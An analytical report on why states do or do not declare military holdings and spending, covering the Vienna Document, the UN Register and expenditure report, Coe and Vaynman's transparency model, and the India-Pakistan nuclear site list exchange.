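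Ukraine did submit data that year, but late. By February, 50 states had done so, and Wezeman and Wezeman give a total of 51 for 2023. According to the OSCE, 55 states submitted data in both 2010 and 2011. Fewer states exchange budgets, and their number has hardly changed. For each of 2020 and 2021, 47 states reported, and 46 did for 2022.

Wezeman and Wezeman obtained the 2023 figures from an OSCE official, and there appears to be no public count for 2024 to 2026. The German government said in December 2025 that states in the rest of the region were still carrying out many visits and inspections.

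The fall from 55 reporting states to 51 matters more than its size suggests, because one of the missing states is Russia, which has the largest army in Europe and whose neighbours most needed the data. Russia also lost less than they did, at least at first. Each state sends its return to all the others, so Russia could stop reporting and still receive data from any government that did not cut it off.

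### Two accounts of the breakdown

Western governments hold Russia responsible. According to Germany, Russia first blocked reform, then used the pandemic as a reason to stop inspections, and permanently abandoned the document in March 2022, after invading Ukraine.

Russian officials blame the breakdown on Western hostility. In April 2026, Iulia Zhdanova told the OSCE's military forum that Russia did not reject arms control in principle (*Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, 2026). But she said Russia saw no basis for new measures unless the West stopped trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it, and that any talks would have to cover NATO's expansion.

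Zhdanova's immediate complaint was that Norway, which was chairing an informal group on European security, had begun to discuss the Vienna Document and the exchange of military information in smaller meetings. She said Russia would not recognise anything agreed without all 57 states, and that talks in the full group would have to start from scratch. The other governments can therefore continue the present exchange without Russia but cannot amend it.

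The Russian account has some support, since NATO did expand towards Russia and some governments cut Russia off from the exchange. However, Gavrilov's letter cannot explain why Russia had refused inspections a year earlier, or why Russia would not account for its troop movements in April 2021, when the other states were still sending it data. The letter's complaints about Ukraine and the Czech Republic also concern steps those countries took after Russia invaded Ukraine.

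Even the Russian PIR Center (2022) called the document one of the few working forms of military cooperation left in Europe. The OSCE itself has also struggled. Its members last agreed on a budget in August 2021, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes an "existential crisis" at the end of 2023.

### Did the exchange fail?

The Vienna Document had no means of preventing the largest war in Europe since 1945. It did not limit how many troops Russia could send to the border, and it set no penalty for refusing to explain them. Confidence-building measures can help two governments that fear each other but want to avoid war, and by the end of 2021 Russia's leaders were preparing to fight.

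A fairer test of the document is whether it gave the other states a useful warning. Its defenders can argue that it did, because a government that was only holding an exercise could easily have invited inspectors to see it. Russia's refusal therefore suggested that it had something to hide. But Russia had also refused in April 2021, and no invasion followed for ten months, which made its refusals hard to interpret. American officials had also been warning their allies since the autumn of 2021, using satellite pictures and other intelligence, so the procedure added little to what the allies knew.

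The Vienna Document's failure before 2021 is harder to excuse. It was meant to make large exercises less alarming, but for years Russia held very large ones with few or no observers, often without breaking the rules. Europe's governments knew about the gaps in the rules but could not close them, because every change needed Russia's consent.

Most of the 51 states that still reported in 2023 belong to NATO and have no reason to fear one another, so the exchange carries little risk for them. It would matter more between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought a war in 2020, but the German government says both apply the document only to a limited extent.

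## Why do so few states report their holdings and spending to the United Nations?

The two UN instruments are much less demanding for governments than the START treaties or the Vienna Document. A state that reports gives no coordinates and admits no inspectors, and it can often copy figures it has already published. Even so, about two-thirds of the UN's 193 members skipped each one in 2025. Few of the states that report to the Register say how many weapons they hold.

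### How the two instruments began

The expenditure report grew out of attempts to cut military budgets. Governments discussed such cuts in the League of Nations and later at the UN, where early proposals aimed to shrink the largest budgets and free money for development aid, according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*. Governments would struggle to agree on a cut of a tenth, for example, without agreeing on what counts as military spending, so a common reporting form was a sensible first step. The General Assembly approved the annual report in December 1980. Governments never made the proposed cuts, but they kept the form as a way to build confidence by comparing their spending.

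The Register dates from December 1991, the year of the Gulf War. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq much of the equipment it used to invade Kuwait, and the founding resolution's aim was to prevent the "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". That history helps explain why the Register mainly covers imports and exports.

Groups of government experts have reviewed both instruments several times since, and many of their changes have given governments more options. Since 2003 states have been able to report small arms as well as major weapons. In 2017 a group reviewing the expenditure report recommended letting governments report only their total military spending.

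### What a government can leave blank

UNODA writes to every government's mission in New York each year. In 2026 it asked for spending figures by 30 April (*Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026*, 2026) and for data on the previous year's arms trade by 31 May (*Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026*, 2026). States face no penalty for missing either date.

A government that traded nothing in the Register's seven main categories should still send a nil report to confirm this. Without one, other governments cannot tell a country that bought no weapons from one that has stopped reporting. Reporting holdings and purchases from domestic industry is optional for all governments.

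The expenditure report comes in four forms. UNODA counted how many governments used each in 2024. The examples come from the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2024), which reproduces the submitted reports.

| Form | What it shows | Returns in 2024 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil report | No military spending | 4 | Andorra, which has no armed forces |
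| Single figure | The total only | 4 | Pakistan |
| Simplified | A few kinds of spending, divided among the services | 26 | Bangladesh |
| Standardized | More than 30 lines, including separate ones for aircraft, ships, missiles and nuclear warheads | 23 | Australia |

A government can choose the longest form and still leave most of it empty. Australia reported spending A$12.6 billion on procurement in 2023 but put the whole amount under "Other", with dashes for aircraft, ships, missiles and every other type of equipment. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, gave more detail, reporting 497.5 million roubles for aircraft and engines, about 43 percent of its procurement. Armenia's return has five lines, and one of them, "defence provision", accounts for 99 percent of the total.

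On the UN spending form, a dash can mean that a government spent nothing or did not break the figure down. Australia explained its dashes in a note. Albania entered dashes for armoured vehicles, artillery and ammunition without saying whether it had bought none or had counted the purchases elsewhere. New START's rules for empty entries prevented this kind of ambiguity.

### How many states report

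Participation figures depend on the date of the count, because governments often report late. The table lists returns by the year they were due, and each return generally covers the previous year.

| Year | Register | Expenditure report |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Over 110 a year | 81 for spending in 2001, the highest ever |
| 2018 to 2022 | 41 in 2021, the lowest ever; 56 in 2022 | Between 30 and 46 a year, including late returns |
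| 2023 | 70 by 31 December 2023; 74 in a later UN count | 62 by 31 December 2023; 63 in a later UN count |
| 2024 | 65 in the UN's first yearbook count; 69 in its fuller one | 54 by July 2024; 57 in the UN yearbook |
| 2025 | 67 by October 2025 | 62 by October 2025 |

The figures up to 2022 and those for 31 December 2023 come from Wezeman and Wezeman. The later counts for 2023 and the first count for 2024 come from a UNODA yearbook preview. The 2025 figures come from UNODA's *Follow-up on Resolutions and Decisions Adopted at the Previous Session* (2025).

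Both instruments lost a large share of their participants and have since regained some. By October 2025, the Register had recovered about a third of its losses since the early 2000s, and the expenditure report had recovered well over half of its fall from a peak of 81 to a low of 30. The recovery has been uneven, with both counts falling in 2024.

Participation in the Register fell to its lowest level since the Register's creation in 2021, but more than 60 states reported in 2024. Officials sometimes describe participation as worse than it is. In December 2024 Jimena Schiaffino, the Argentine chair of a new expert group on the Register, said that it had reached its lowest level ever, according to Ebo's *Opening of the session* (2024), the record of the group's first meeting.

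### Why the counts differ

Wezeman and Wezeman's figures, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), often differ slightly from the UN's, partly because some states submit their returns late. The UN's 2022 report on military spending contained 32 national returns, and another 13 arrived after it came out. SIPRI closed its count for 2023 on the last day of that year, but the UN could add later returns.

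Both main public sources are incomplete. The Secretary-General's annual report leaves out late returns, and the Register's online database is missing other returns because of technical problems, as UNODA acknowledges. Wezeman and Wezeman therefore combined the two sources and consulted UNODA.

The UN's own figures also conflict. The conventional arms chapter of UNODA's *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook 2024* (2025) gives 65 Register returns for 2024 in its introduction and 69 in its detailed section. UNODA had earlier published a preview with the lower figure, so it probably updated the detailed section but not the introduction.

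Sources put the number of states that reported to the Register in 2023 at between 70 and 75. These differences are too small to affect the overall trend, since every figure is far above 41 and far below 110.

### More returns, but few holdings

The recovery in participation has added little information about the size of armed forces. In their Register returns for 2023, 15 states (about one UN member in 13) gave their weapons holdings, up from 12 for 2022, and 5 gave their purchases from national production, up from 4.

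Governments were much more willing to report trade in small arms than in major weapons. In 2024, 56 returns covered small arms, while 35 listed exports of major weapons and 32 listed imports. But small-arms figures are of little use to a country worried about a neighbour's major weapons, such as tanks.

A country could try to estimate a neighbour's holdings by adding up the neighbour's reported imports since 1992, when the Register's data begin. The total would miss weapons the neighbour had bought earlier or built at home, and would include some it had since scrapped or lost.

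### Which large powers report

Most of the largest arms exporters report their trade regularly. Of the ten largest in 2018–22, only Russia did not report for 2022. Fewer of the largest military spenders report their spending.

| | Register, for trade in 2022 | Expenditure report, for spending in 2022 | Expenditure report, 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No |
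| Russia | No | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |

The United States submitted a simplified form on 22 April 2024, its first expenditure report since the one covering 2015. It also missed the Register's 2022 round, but in 2023 it sent returns for both 2021 and 2022.

China and Russia had reported their spending more recently than the United States, but neither reported in the 2023 or 2024 rounds. France, Germany and Japan all reported in 2024. The UN had received 54 reports by July of that year. Comparing that count with UNODA's regional totals shows that the three that arrived later all came from its group of "Western European and other States", so none came from China, India, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

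Russia reported to the Register for every year except 2011 until it submitted no return for 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. Saudi Arabia has never reported to either instrument.

### States with nothing to report

Some of the governments that don't report have nothing to declare. Small countries rarely buy tanks or warships, so in many years they would only have to send the Register a nil report. UNODA received only 8 nil reports in 2024. By UNODA's count, 175 states have reported to the Register at least once, so most of the states that don't report now have done so before. Many probably stopped because they had no trade to report.

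If so, less information has been lost than the fall in participation suggests, which would fit UNODA's estimate that the Register still covers most of the arms trade.

This explanation does not apply to the expenditure report. Almost every country has armed forces to pay for, and only 4 of the 57 returns in 2024 were nil reports. Yet no African government reported its spending that year, while eight African governments reported to the Register.

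### Too few staff, or too little interest

The best-documented case of a staff shortage hindering reporting comes from the United States. A State Department official told Wezeman and Wezeman that staffing problems had prevented the country from reporting to the Register in 2022. A government of that size could have found somebody to complete the form, so reporting had evidently become a low priority.

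European governments have been careless too. The OSCE collects figures on arms transfers in the Register's categories and format, and has published the returns since 2017. Three OSCE states sent their figures for 2022 to the OSCE but not to the Register. Those figures had already been compiled and released, so neither the effort of compiling them nor secrecy is a convincing reason for the omission.

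The pattern is similar for military spending. SIPRI and UNODA have trained officials to complete the form from budgets their governments have already published. Poland, a NATO member with a public defence budget, did not report in 2024. Canada, Greece, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom had not reported by July, and only three more reports arrived after that, so at least two of these five did not report either.

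If neglect is a large part of the problem, reminders should help, and for a time they did. In 2023, when UNODA made a special effort to encourage reporting, ten more states in the Americas reported to the Register than the year before. But the gains are easily lost. Although more than 60 officials attended a workshop on military spending in April 2024, the number of expenditure returns from Latin America and the Caribbean fell from 13 to 9.

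### Does anyone use the data?

Officials may also neglect the returns because they doubt that anyone will read them. Schiaffino told the expert group that it was crucial above all for countries to make more productive use of the Register. The group planned a session on how researchers and policymakers use its data.

Neither UN instrument has a procedure like the Vienna Document's for demanding an explanation. UNODA suggests that officials from different countries meet to discuss their spending reports, and it offers to help regional organisations arrange these talks, but the meetings are optional. A government that wants to know a rival's budget can also turn to SIPRI, which publishes estimates for most countries whether or not they report to the UN.

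Doubts about the data probably make it easier for busy officials to put off filling in the form. But these doubts do not explain why participation rose sharply between 2021 and 2023, since there is little sign that governments had begun to use the returns more.

### Overlap with the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, sets common standards for the trade in conventional weapons. It had 116 parties at the end of 2024, and they must report their exports and imports every year. A government that has completed the treaty's form may see little point in giving the Register much the same information.

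Governments can now avoid the extra work by letting UNODA treat their treaty report as a Register return. In 2025 they agreed to this for 41 of 70 treaty reports, equal to well over half the number of Register returns that year. UNODA partly attributes higher participation in 2022–2024 to this arrangement. The treaty may therefore have reduced the number of Register returns at first and increased it later.

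A treaty report covers only trade, so a government that relies on it counts as participating in the Register without disclosing its holdings. The treaty does not cover military spending either, so it cannot be the reason so few governments report that.

### Where secrecy matters

Egypt, Pakistan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were among the ten largest arms importers in 2018–22, but none of them reported to the Register for 2022. Egypt has reported only once, for 1992, and Qatar three times. Pakistan reported 22 times but stopped after its report for 2015. In 2024 Pakistan reported its military spending, but only as a single figure.

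These governments must have plenty to report, so they most likely stay silent because they want secrecy. Their silence hides only some of their purchases, because the countries that sell to them usually report. When the seller's report is also incomplete, the Register can miss a delivery entirely. For example, the American report for 2022 left out combat aircraft delivered to Qatar, and Qatar filed no report that would have revealed the omission.

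Holdings are easier to keep out of the Register than imports because a seller's report doesn't reveal the buyer's total stock. But many governments that leave the holdings section blank are willing to share the information elsewhere. In 2023, 51 states took part in the Vienna Document's confidential exchange, while only 12 states worldwide reported their holdings to the Register.

The OSCE exchange is more detailed than the UN Register, so the sensitivity of the numbers cannot fully explain why so few states report to the Register. A government that reports to the OSCE receives its neighbours' figures in return, and the public does not see the figures it submits. If it publishes its holdings in the Register, everyone can read them, including governments that have disclosed nothing.

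A state's political system also seems to affect whether it reports. James Lebovic's *Democracies and Transparency* (2006), a statistical study of the Register's first decade, found that democracies were more likely to do so. Democracies usually publish more about their armed forces already, so a UN return requires little extra disclosure. Recent returns broadly fit this pattern, since 37 of the 70 for 2022 came from Europe. But many European states also report to the OSCE, so a regional habit of reporting may explain part of the difference.

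Secrecy therefore explains why several important countries are absent and why some holdings go unreported. It is a poor explanation for most of the decline in reporting since the early 2000s, because the governments that stopped had reported before and many probably had very little to hide.

### Attempts to improve the Register

The expert groups have tried to raise participation without making the Register compulsory. States followed the 2022 group's advice and set up an informal "group of friends" to promote it. The next expert group had 19 members and planned three sessions between December 2024 and May 2025. Adedeji Ebo, the UN official who opened the first session, asked members to explore how the Register's participation, scope and use affect one another.

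These aims can conflict, because covering more weapons might make the Register's data more useful, but each return would take longer to prepare and might reveal more. The group's programme included presentations on uncrewed vessels and ammunition, and Schiaffino mentioned military AI as a further challenge. The group worked by consensus, so a single expert could block a recommendation.

Russia told a General Assembly committee in 2025 that the Register was a key transparency mechanism, but it was sceptical about expanding it, according to a United Nations transcript. One of its objections was that others had used the Register to set the terms of arms embargoes. The Security Council had used the Register's categories to define the weapons it banned in resolutions on North Korea and Iran.

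When UNODA asked governments for their reports in February 2026, the Register still had seven main categories, plus small arms. UNODA also said it would accept information on holdings and domestic procurement, which governments could still leave out.

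## Under what conditions have states declared sensitive holdings?

Moscow and Washington gave each other the coordinates of their missile bases, yet most UN members will not publish how many tanks they own. Six conditions might explain why governments declare sensitive holdings in some cases and refuse in others:

1. The data serve a limit, or some other bargain, that both sides want.
2. The items are discrete and lasting, and take a long time to build.
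3. The rival can already see many of them.
4. Somebody other than the declaring state can check the declaration.
5. A rival that knows how many items there are, and where, still cannot easily destroy, copy or counter them.
6. The channel is reciprocal, routine and confidential.

Good political relations may be a seventh condition, but this is disputed. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought more than once and come close to war several times in that period.

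### A model of the trade-off

Several of these conditions concern the transparency-security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) model formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that gives each what it would have gained by arming and saves both the cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by letting the other side inspect, but that inspectors may also learn other things.

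In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack or a build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to war or an arms race.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to start arming in secret. This costs money and may not succeed.
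4. A receives a signal about what B did. The signal can miss secret arming but never gives a false alarm, and it is more reliable if B has admitted monitors.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the whole dispute is worth 100. In a war or arms race, A would end up with 60 and B with 30, and the remaining 10 would be lost. If B managed to arm first, it could expect 80. An attempt would reduce B's payoff by 7.5 and have a one in four chance of succeeding before A could react.

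A will not accept less than 60 in a deal, so it can offer B at most 40. B will keep the deal only if cheating pays no better:

D ≥ −c + pN + (1 − p)[dP + (1 − d)D]

In this example, state B gets 40 from its deal with state A. B can cheat by arming, which costs 7.5 and has a one in four chance of success. If B succeeds, it gets 80. If it fails, A catches the attempt with probability d and B gets only 30; otherwise B keeps its 40. Cheating is therefore worth 42.5 − 7.5d on average, compared with 40 for keeping the deal, so B stays honest only if A has at least a one in three chance of catching a failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

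If A's satellites catch only one in five attempts to cheat, a deal requires B to admit inspectors. Suppose limited inspections catch 60 percent of attempts but also reveal enough about B's defences to raise A's payoff from a conflict to 63 and lower B's to 27. A would then insist on at least 63, leaving up to 37 for B. Cheating would bring B about 36, so a deal is still possible.

Unlimited inspections might catch 95 percent of attempts to cheat, but they would also raise A's payoff from attacking to 70. A would then accept no less than 70 of the 100 to be shared, leaving B at most 30. B could get 35 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal therefore fails even if the inspectors are certain to catch every violation, because it breaks what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

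| Monitoring | Chance of catching B | A's payoff from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellites | 20% | 60 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Good satellites | 40% | 60 | A deal without inspections |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 63 | A deal with inspections |
| Unlimited inspections | 95% | 70 | No deal, because B would be too exposed |

In the model, if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Fear of cheating therefore prevents an agreement only when inspections are too dangerous for the inspected state.

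### What their cases show

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Limits on air forces would have required factory inspections, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had learned of the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister put it, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

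Two American-Soviet negotiations show the effect of better satellites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspections because satellites could by then count silos and submarines. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could see.

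The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles that satellites could easily lose track of, so it needed inspectors, but its negotiators limited what the inspectors would learn. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. The missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. American engineers built an X-ray device that measured the second stage inside a closed canister, so inspectors at the factory gate could tell which missile was leaving without seeing how it was built.

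Iraq shows that a state may resist inspectors even after it has stopped the activity they are looking for. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials largely took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

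The INF case is the most persuasive, because the two governments failed to agree in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987 over much the same missiles. But part of what changed was Soviet opinion. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected to inspections of conventional forces because foreigners would "see all that shame" of disorganised Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that the army was mostly protecting its own reputation. The danger of inspections depends on who is judging it, so it is hard to measure without looking at whether the state eventually agreed.

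### When secrecy is part of the weapon

A state cannot deter a rival with a force the rival doesn't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to discuss this problem. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine to destroy the world in response to an attack but fails to announce it in time. Revealing a secret capability may impress a rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to find a countermeasure.

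Green and Long argue in their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that states reveal more military capabilities than scholars had assumed. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it by other means and doubt that the rival can counter it. For example, a navy with only one secret method of tracking submarines would risk losing it by revealing it, but a navy with several methods could reveal one, especially if the rival would need ten years to build quieter submarines.

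The START parties could declare so much partly because knowing how many weapons a rival has does not always reveal where they are. A Russian planner who knows the number of American missile submarines, for example, still cannot find the ones at sea. But a state whose advantage depends on a single technique loses much of that advantage by describing it. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the further risk that a technology may spread once a state reveals it.

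However, Green and Long write about a state that chooses when to disclose and to whom. A state that owes a declaration every six months can choose neither, so its government has to be comfortable with disclosure even in years when it would prefer to be silent. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2012) complained that advocates of nuclear openness rarely ask whether more openness could weaken deterrence.

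### Why the channel matters

Governments often know about another country's violations but keep quiet, because publishing the evidence would show how they got it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation can help by receiving such intelligence and acting on it without releasing it. They studied the known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons and found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

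In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations may undermine the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it.

This evidence concerns what governments say about each other, so applying it to what they say about themselves requires a further inference. More direct evidence is that many European governments report their holdings under the confidential Vienna Document but not to the public UN Register. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from challenging false declarations, because they never see them.

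### Scoring the exchanges

The table applies the conditions to six exchanges. The biological weapons column refers to the Soviet programme and the declarations that began in 1986.

| | START I and New START | CFE Treaty | Vienna Document | UN Register (holdings) | UN expenditure report | Biological weapons declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bargain both sides want | Yes, until about 2022 | In 1990, but not for Russia by 2007 | Partly | No | No | No |
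| Discrete, lasting items that are slow to build | Missiles yes, warheads less so | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Already visible to the rival | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Varies | Varies | No |
| Independent checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disclosure does little military harm | Mostly, until 2022 | Mostly | Mostly, in peacetime | Varies | Yes | No |
| Reciprocal, routine and confidential | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Routine only | Routine only | Partly |
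| Relations at the start | Improving | Improving | Improving | Improving | Poor | Starting to improve |
| Result | Detailed until 2023, with a gap | Detailed until Russia stopped in 2007 | 51 states in 2023, without Russia | 15 states for 2023 | 57 states in 2024 | Incomplete and false |

The CFE Treaty is some of the best evidence that a shared bargain matters. Russian tanks were as easy to count in 2007 as in 1990, and inspectors were still available. But Russia no longer wanted the limits, and it stopped sending data.

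New START is harder to interpret because two conditions changed at about the same time. In 2023 Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but it had tied the treaty to American support for Ukraine, and the war had made its bomber bases riskier to open to inspectors. Either change might have been enough to end the data exchange.

It is difficult to classify what the Vienna Document's members got in return for reporting. They all gained something if neighbours stopped mistaking exercises for invasions, but this was a weaker reason to report than a limit on the other side's tanks, and it did not apply to a government that was planning an invasion.

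The two UN instruments show that some of the conditions have little effect by themselves. Tanks and warships are easy to count, and a national budget total rarely helps anyone plan an attack, but most governments still leave the forms blank because they get nothing in return.

The military harm score in the biological weapons column depends on the country. A government with a purely defensive laboratory could declare it with little risk, but the Soviet Union could not declare its programme truthfully without admitting that it was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

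### A test: India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan offer a useful test because their exchange has lasted a long time without arms limits or inspections, both of which supported START. Under an agreement they signed on 31 December 1988, neither may attack the other's nuclear installations. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces the text, which has only three articles. Each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change. The definition covers reactors, enrichment plants and any other site, civilian or military, that holds nuclear fuel or a significant quantity of radioactive material.

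The latest exchange took place on 1 January 2026. Pakistan gave its list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, and India gave its list to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). India's foreign ministry called it the 35th consecutive exchange, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (Rediff, 2026).

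It came less than eight months after a serious military clash. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to a SIPRI yearbook quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

Some also speculated that India had deliberately hit a nuclear site at Kirana Hills. General Anil Chauhan, India's former defence chief, denied this in August 2026. He suggests in The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) that a drone looking for radars near Sargodha may have come down there by accident.

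#### Why they agreed

India and Pakistan both wanted protection from air attack. After Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that at a 1983 meeting in Vienna, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such a raid by bombing nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India was worried too, because the United States was supplying Pakistan with F-16 fighters that could reach Indian reactors.

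The leaders of India and Pakistan publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their officials then held three rounds of talks. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contact about how the agreement was working, but the final text has none. India thought the annual lists made the clause unnecessary and suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections, which Pakistan had long promoted.

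#### How the case fits the conditions

The exchange serves a bargain that both sides want, even though it doesn't limit weapons. It is also reciprocal, routine and confidential. Most of the listed items are large, permanent buildings, and each side could probably find the other's power reactors without a list.

Nobody checks the lists, which is evidence against the idea that states will exchange sensitive data only if they can verify it. But the lack of checks also makes the lists less reliable. Toby Dalton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), judged it almost certain that neither side declares the sites where it stores and operates nuclear weapons. If he is right, the two governments have kept the military risk low by leaving out the places a rival would most like to find.

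The purpose of the list also gives each government some reason to be honest about its other sites. The ban covers every nuclear installation, listed or not, but a pilot cannot deliberately avoid one he does not know about. A government that omits a reactor therefore makes an accidental attack on it more likely. New START's lists gave the declaring states no comparable protection, which is one reason the treaty needed inspectors.

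Dalton thought any stabilising effect of the agreement had long since disappeared, but Mehmood argues that the agreement ended fears of attack and let both armies guard their nuclear sites with fewer forces, without making either side dangerously vulnerable. His claim about fear is too strong. In a UN press release that he himself cites, from 29 May 1998, the day after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, Pakistan threatened massive retaliation if anyone attacked its nuclear installations. By then the two countries had exchanged lists seven times.

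The exchange has also led to little else on nuclear sites. India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has refused, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* dates the two countries' last official dialogue on nuclear measures to December 2012. The exchange may have survived partly because it requires so little of either side.

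### Do states disclose only after a rivalry has eased?

Sceptics of arms control would say that the six conditions miss the main cause. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, cites the strategist Colin Gray and doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, likewise treats the hope that limits will solve the problems of deterrence as wishful thinking. On this view, rivals declare their holdings once they no longer have much to fear from each other, and the exchange is then wrongly credited with improving relations that had already improved.

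The timing gives the sceptics considerable support. The INF, Vienna, CFE and START exchanges all began between 1987 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending. India and Pakistan signed their agreement during a brief thaw, when Rajiv Gandhi visited Benazir Bhutto shortly after she became prime minister.

Some exchanges have continued despite bad relations, however. Russia and the United States kept sending each other New START data for nine years after Russia seized Crimea. India and Pakistan exchanged lists during the military standoff of 2001–02 and again after the fighting of 2025. An article in War on the Rocks that looks beyond the American-Russian record also concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods.

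Some of the thaws may have had another cause. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. Gorbachev fits this account well, but Bhutto fits it less well because Pakistan's military ruler had made the original promise three years before her government signed the agreement.

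Better relations therefore seem to help governments start an exchange, but to matter less once it is routine. The objection is also weaker for declarations than for limits, because a state can tell its rival how many missiles it has and still keep all of them. But a state whose plans depend on surprise has good reason to refuse even a declaration, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine.

### Which conditions look necessary?

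The best-supported condition is a bargain that both sides want. Each detailed exchange between rivals served such a bargain, and Russia stopped taking part in the CFE exchange when it no longer wanted its side of the bargain. But the argument is circular if the only evidence that both sides wanted a bargain is that the exchange lasted. Testing it requires separate evidence of what each government wanted, such as Pakistan's fear of an air raid years before the agreement.

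States also seem to declare sensitive holdings only when the military harm from doing so is tolerable. No state in these cases routinely reported the current position of a force that relied on hiding to survive. Governments can often meet this condition by adjusting what they declare. The START parties left out the movements of missiles on patrol, and India and Pakistan apparently left out their weapons sites.

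Existing visibility of a state's holdings and independent checks can partly substitute for each other. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that an arms limit needs at least one of them, because a state will not restrain itself if its rival can cheat unseen. SALT I relied on satellites alone, while the INF Treaty added inspectors because satellites were not enough. A data exchange that sets no arms limit can survive with very little checking, but each side then has less reason to believe the other's data.

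Satellites and inspectors are more effective when holdings are discrete, lasting items. This helps states make declarations but isn't required, since some governments report their military budgets every year.

Reciprocity, routine and confidentiality do not matter equally to the channel. Reciprocity is close to necessary between rivals, since Washington withheld its New START database within weeks of Russia suspending the treaty. NATO members, however, kept sending Moscow their CFE Treaty data for almost four years without receiving any. Routine makes a missing declaration easy to notice. Confidentiality is useful but not essential, because the START I parties allowed much of their data to become public after three months.

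These judgements rest on only seven exchanges, including the one between India and Pakistan, while six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations. The exchanges are not independent. The same two governments negotiated the INF Treaty, START I and New START and copied rules from one to the next, and the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document were negotiated in the same city and completed in the same year. Anyone scoring the exchanges also knows how each one ended, which makes it tempting to read a condition into the successes.

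Coe and Vaynman's research helps with one of these problems because they also studied failed negotiations. They note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't increase the number of cases.

Changes within a single exchange are more informative than comparisons between exchanges, because the weapons and governments stay roughly the same. Even then, several conditions tend to change together. When Russia stopped sending CFE data in 2007, it had lost interest in the limits, but its relations with NATO were also getting worse. The conditions would be easier to test if one changed without the others. For example, if Russia resumed detailed declarations while the war in Ukraine continued and no new limit was in prospect, a shared bargain would look much less necessary for disclosure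 than it does now.

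## Could military AI holdings be counted and checked?

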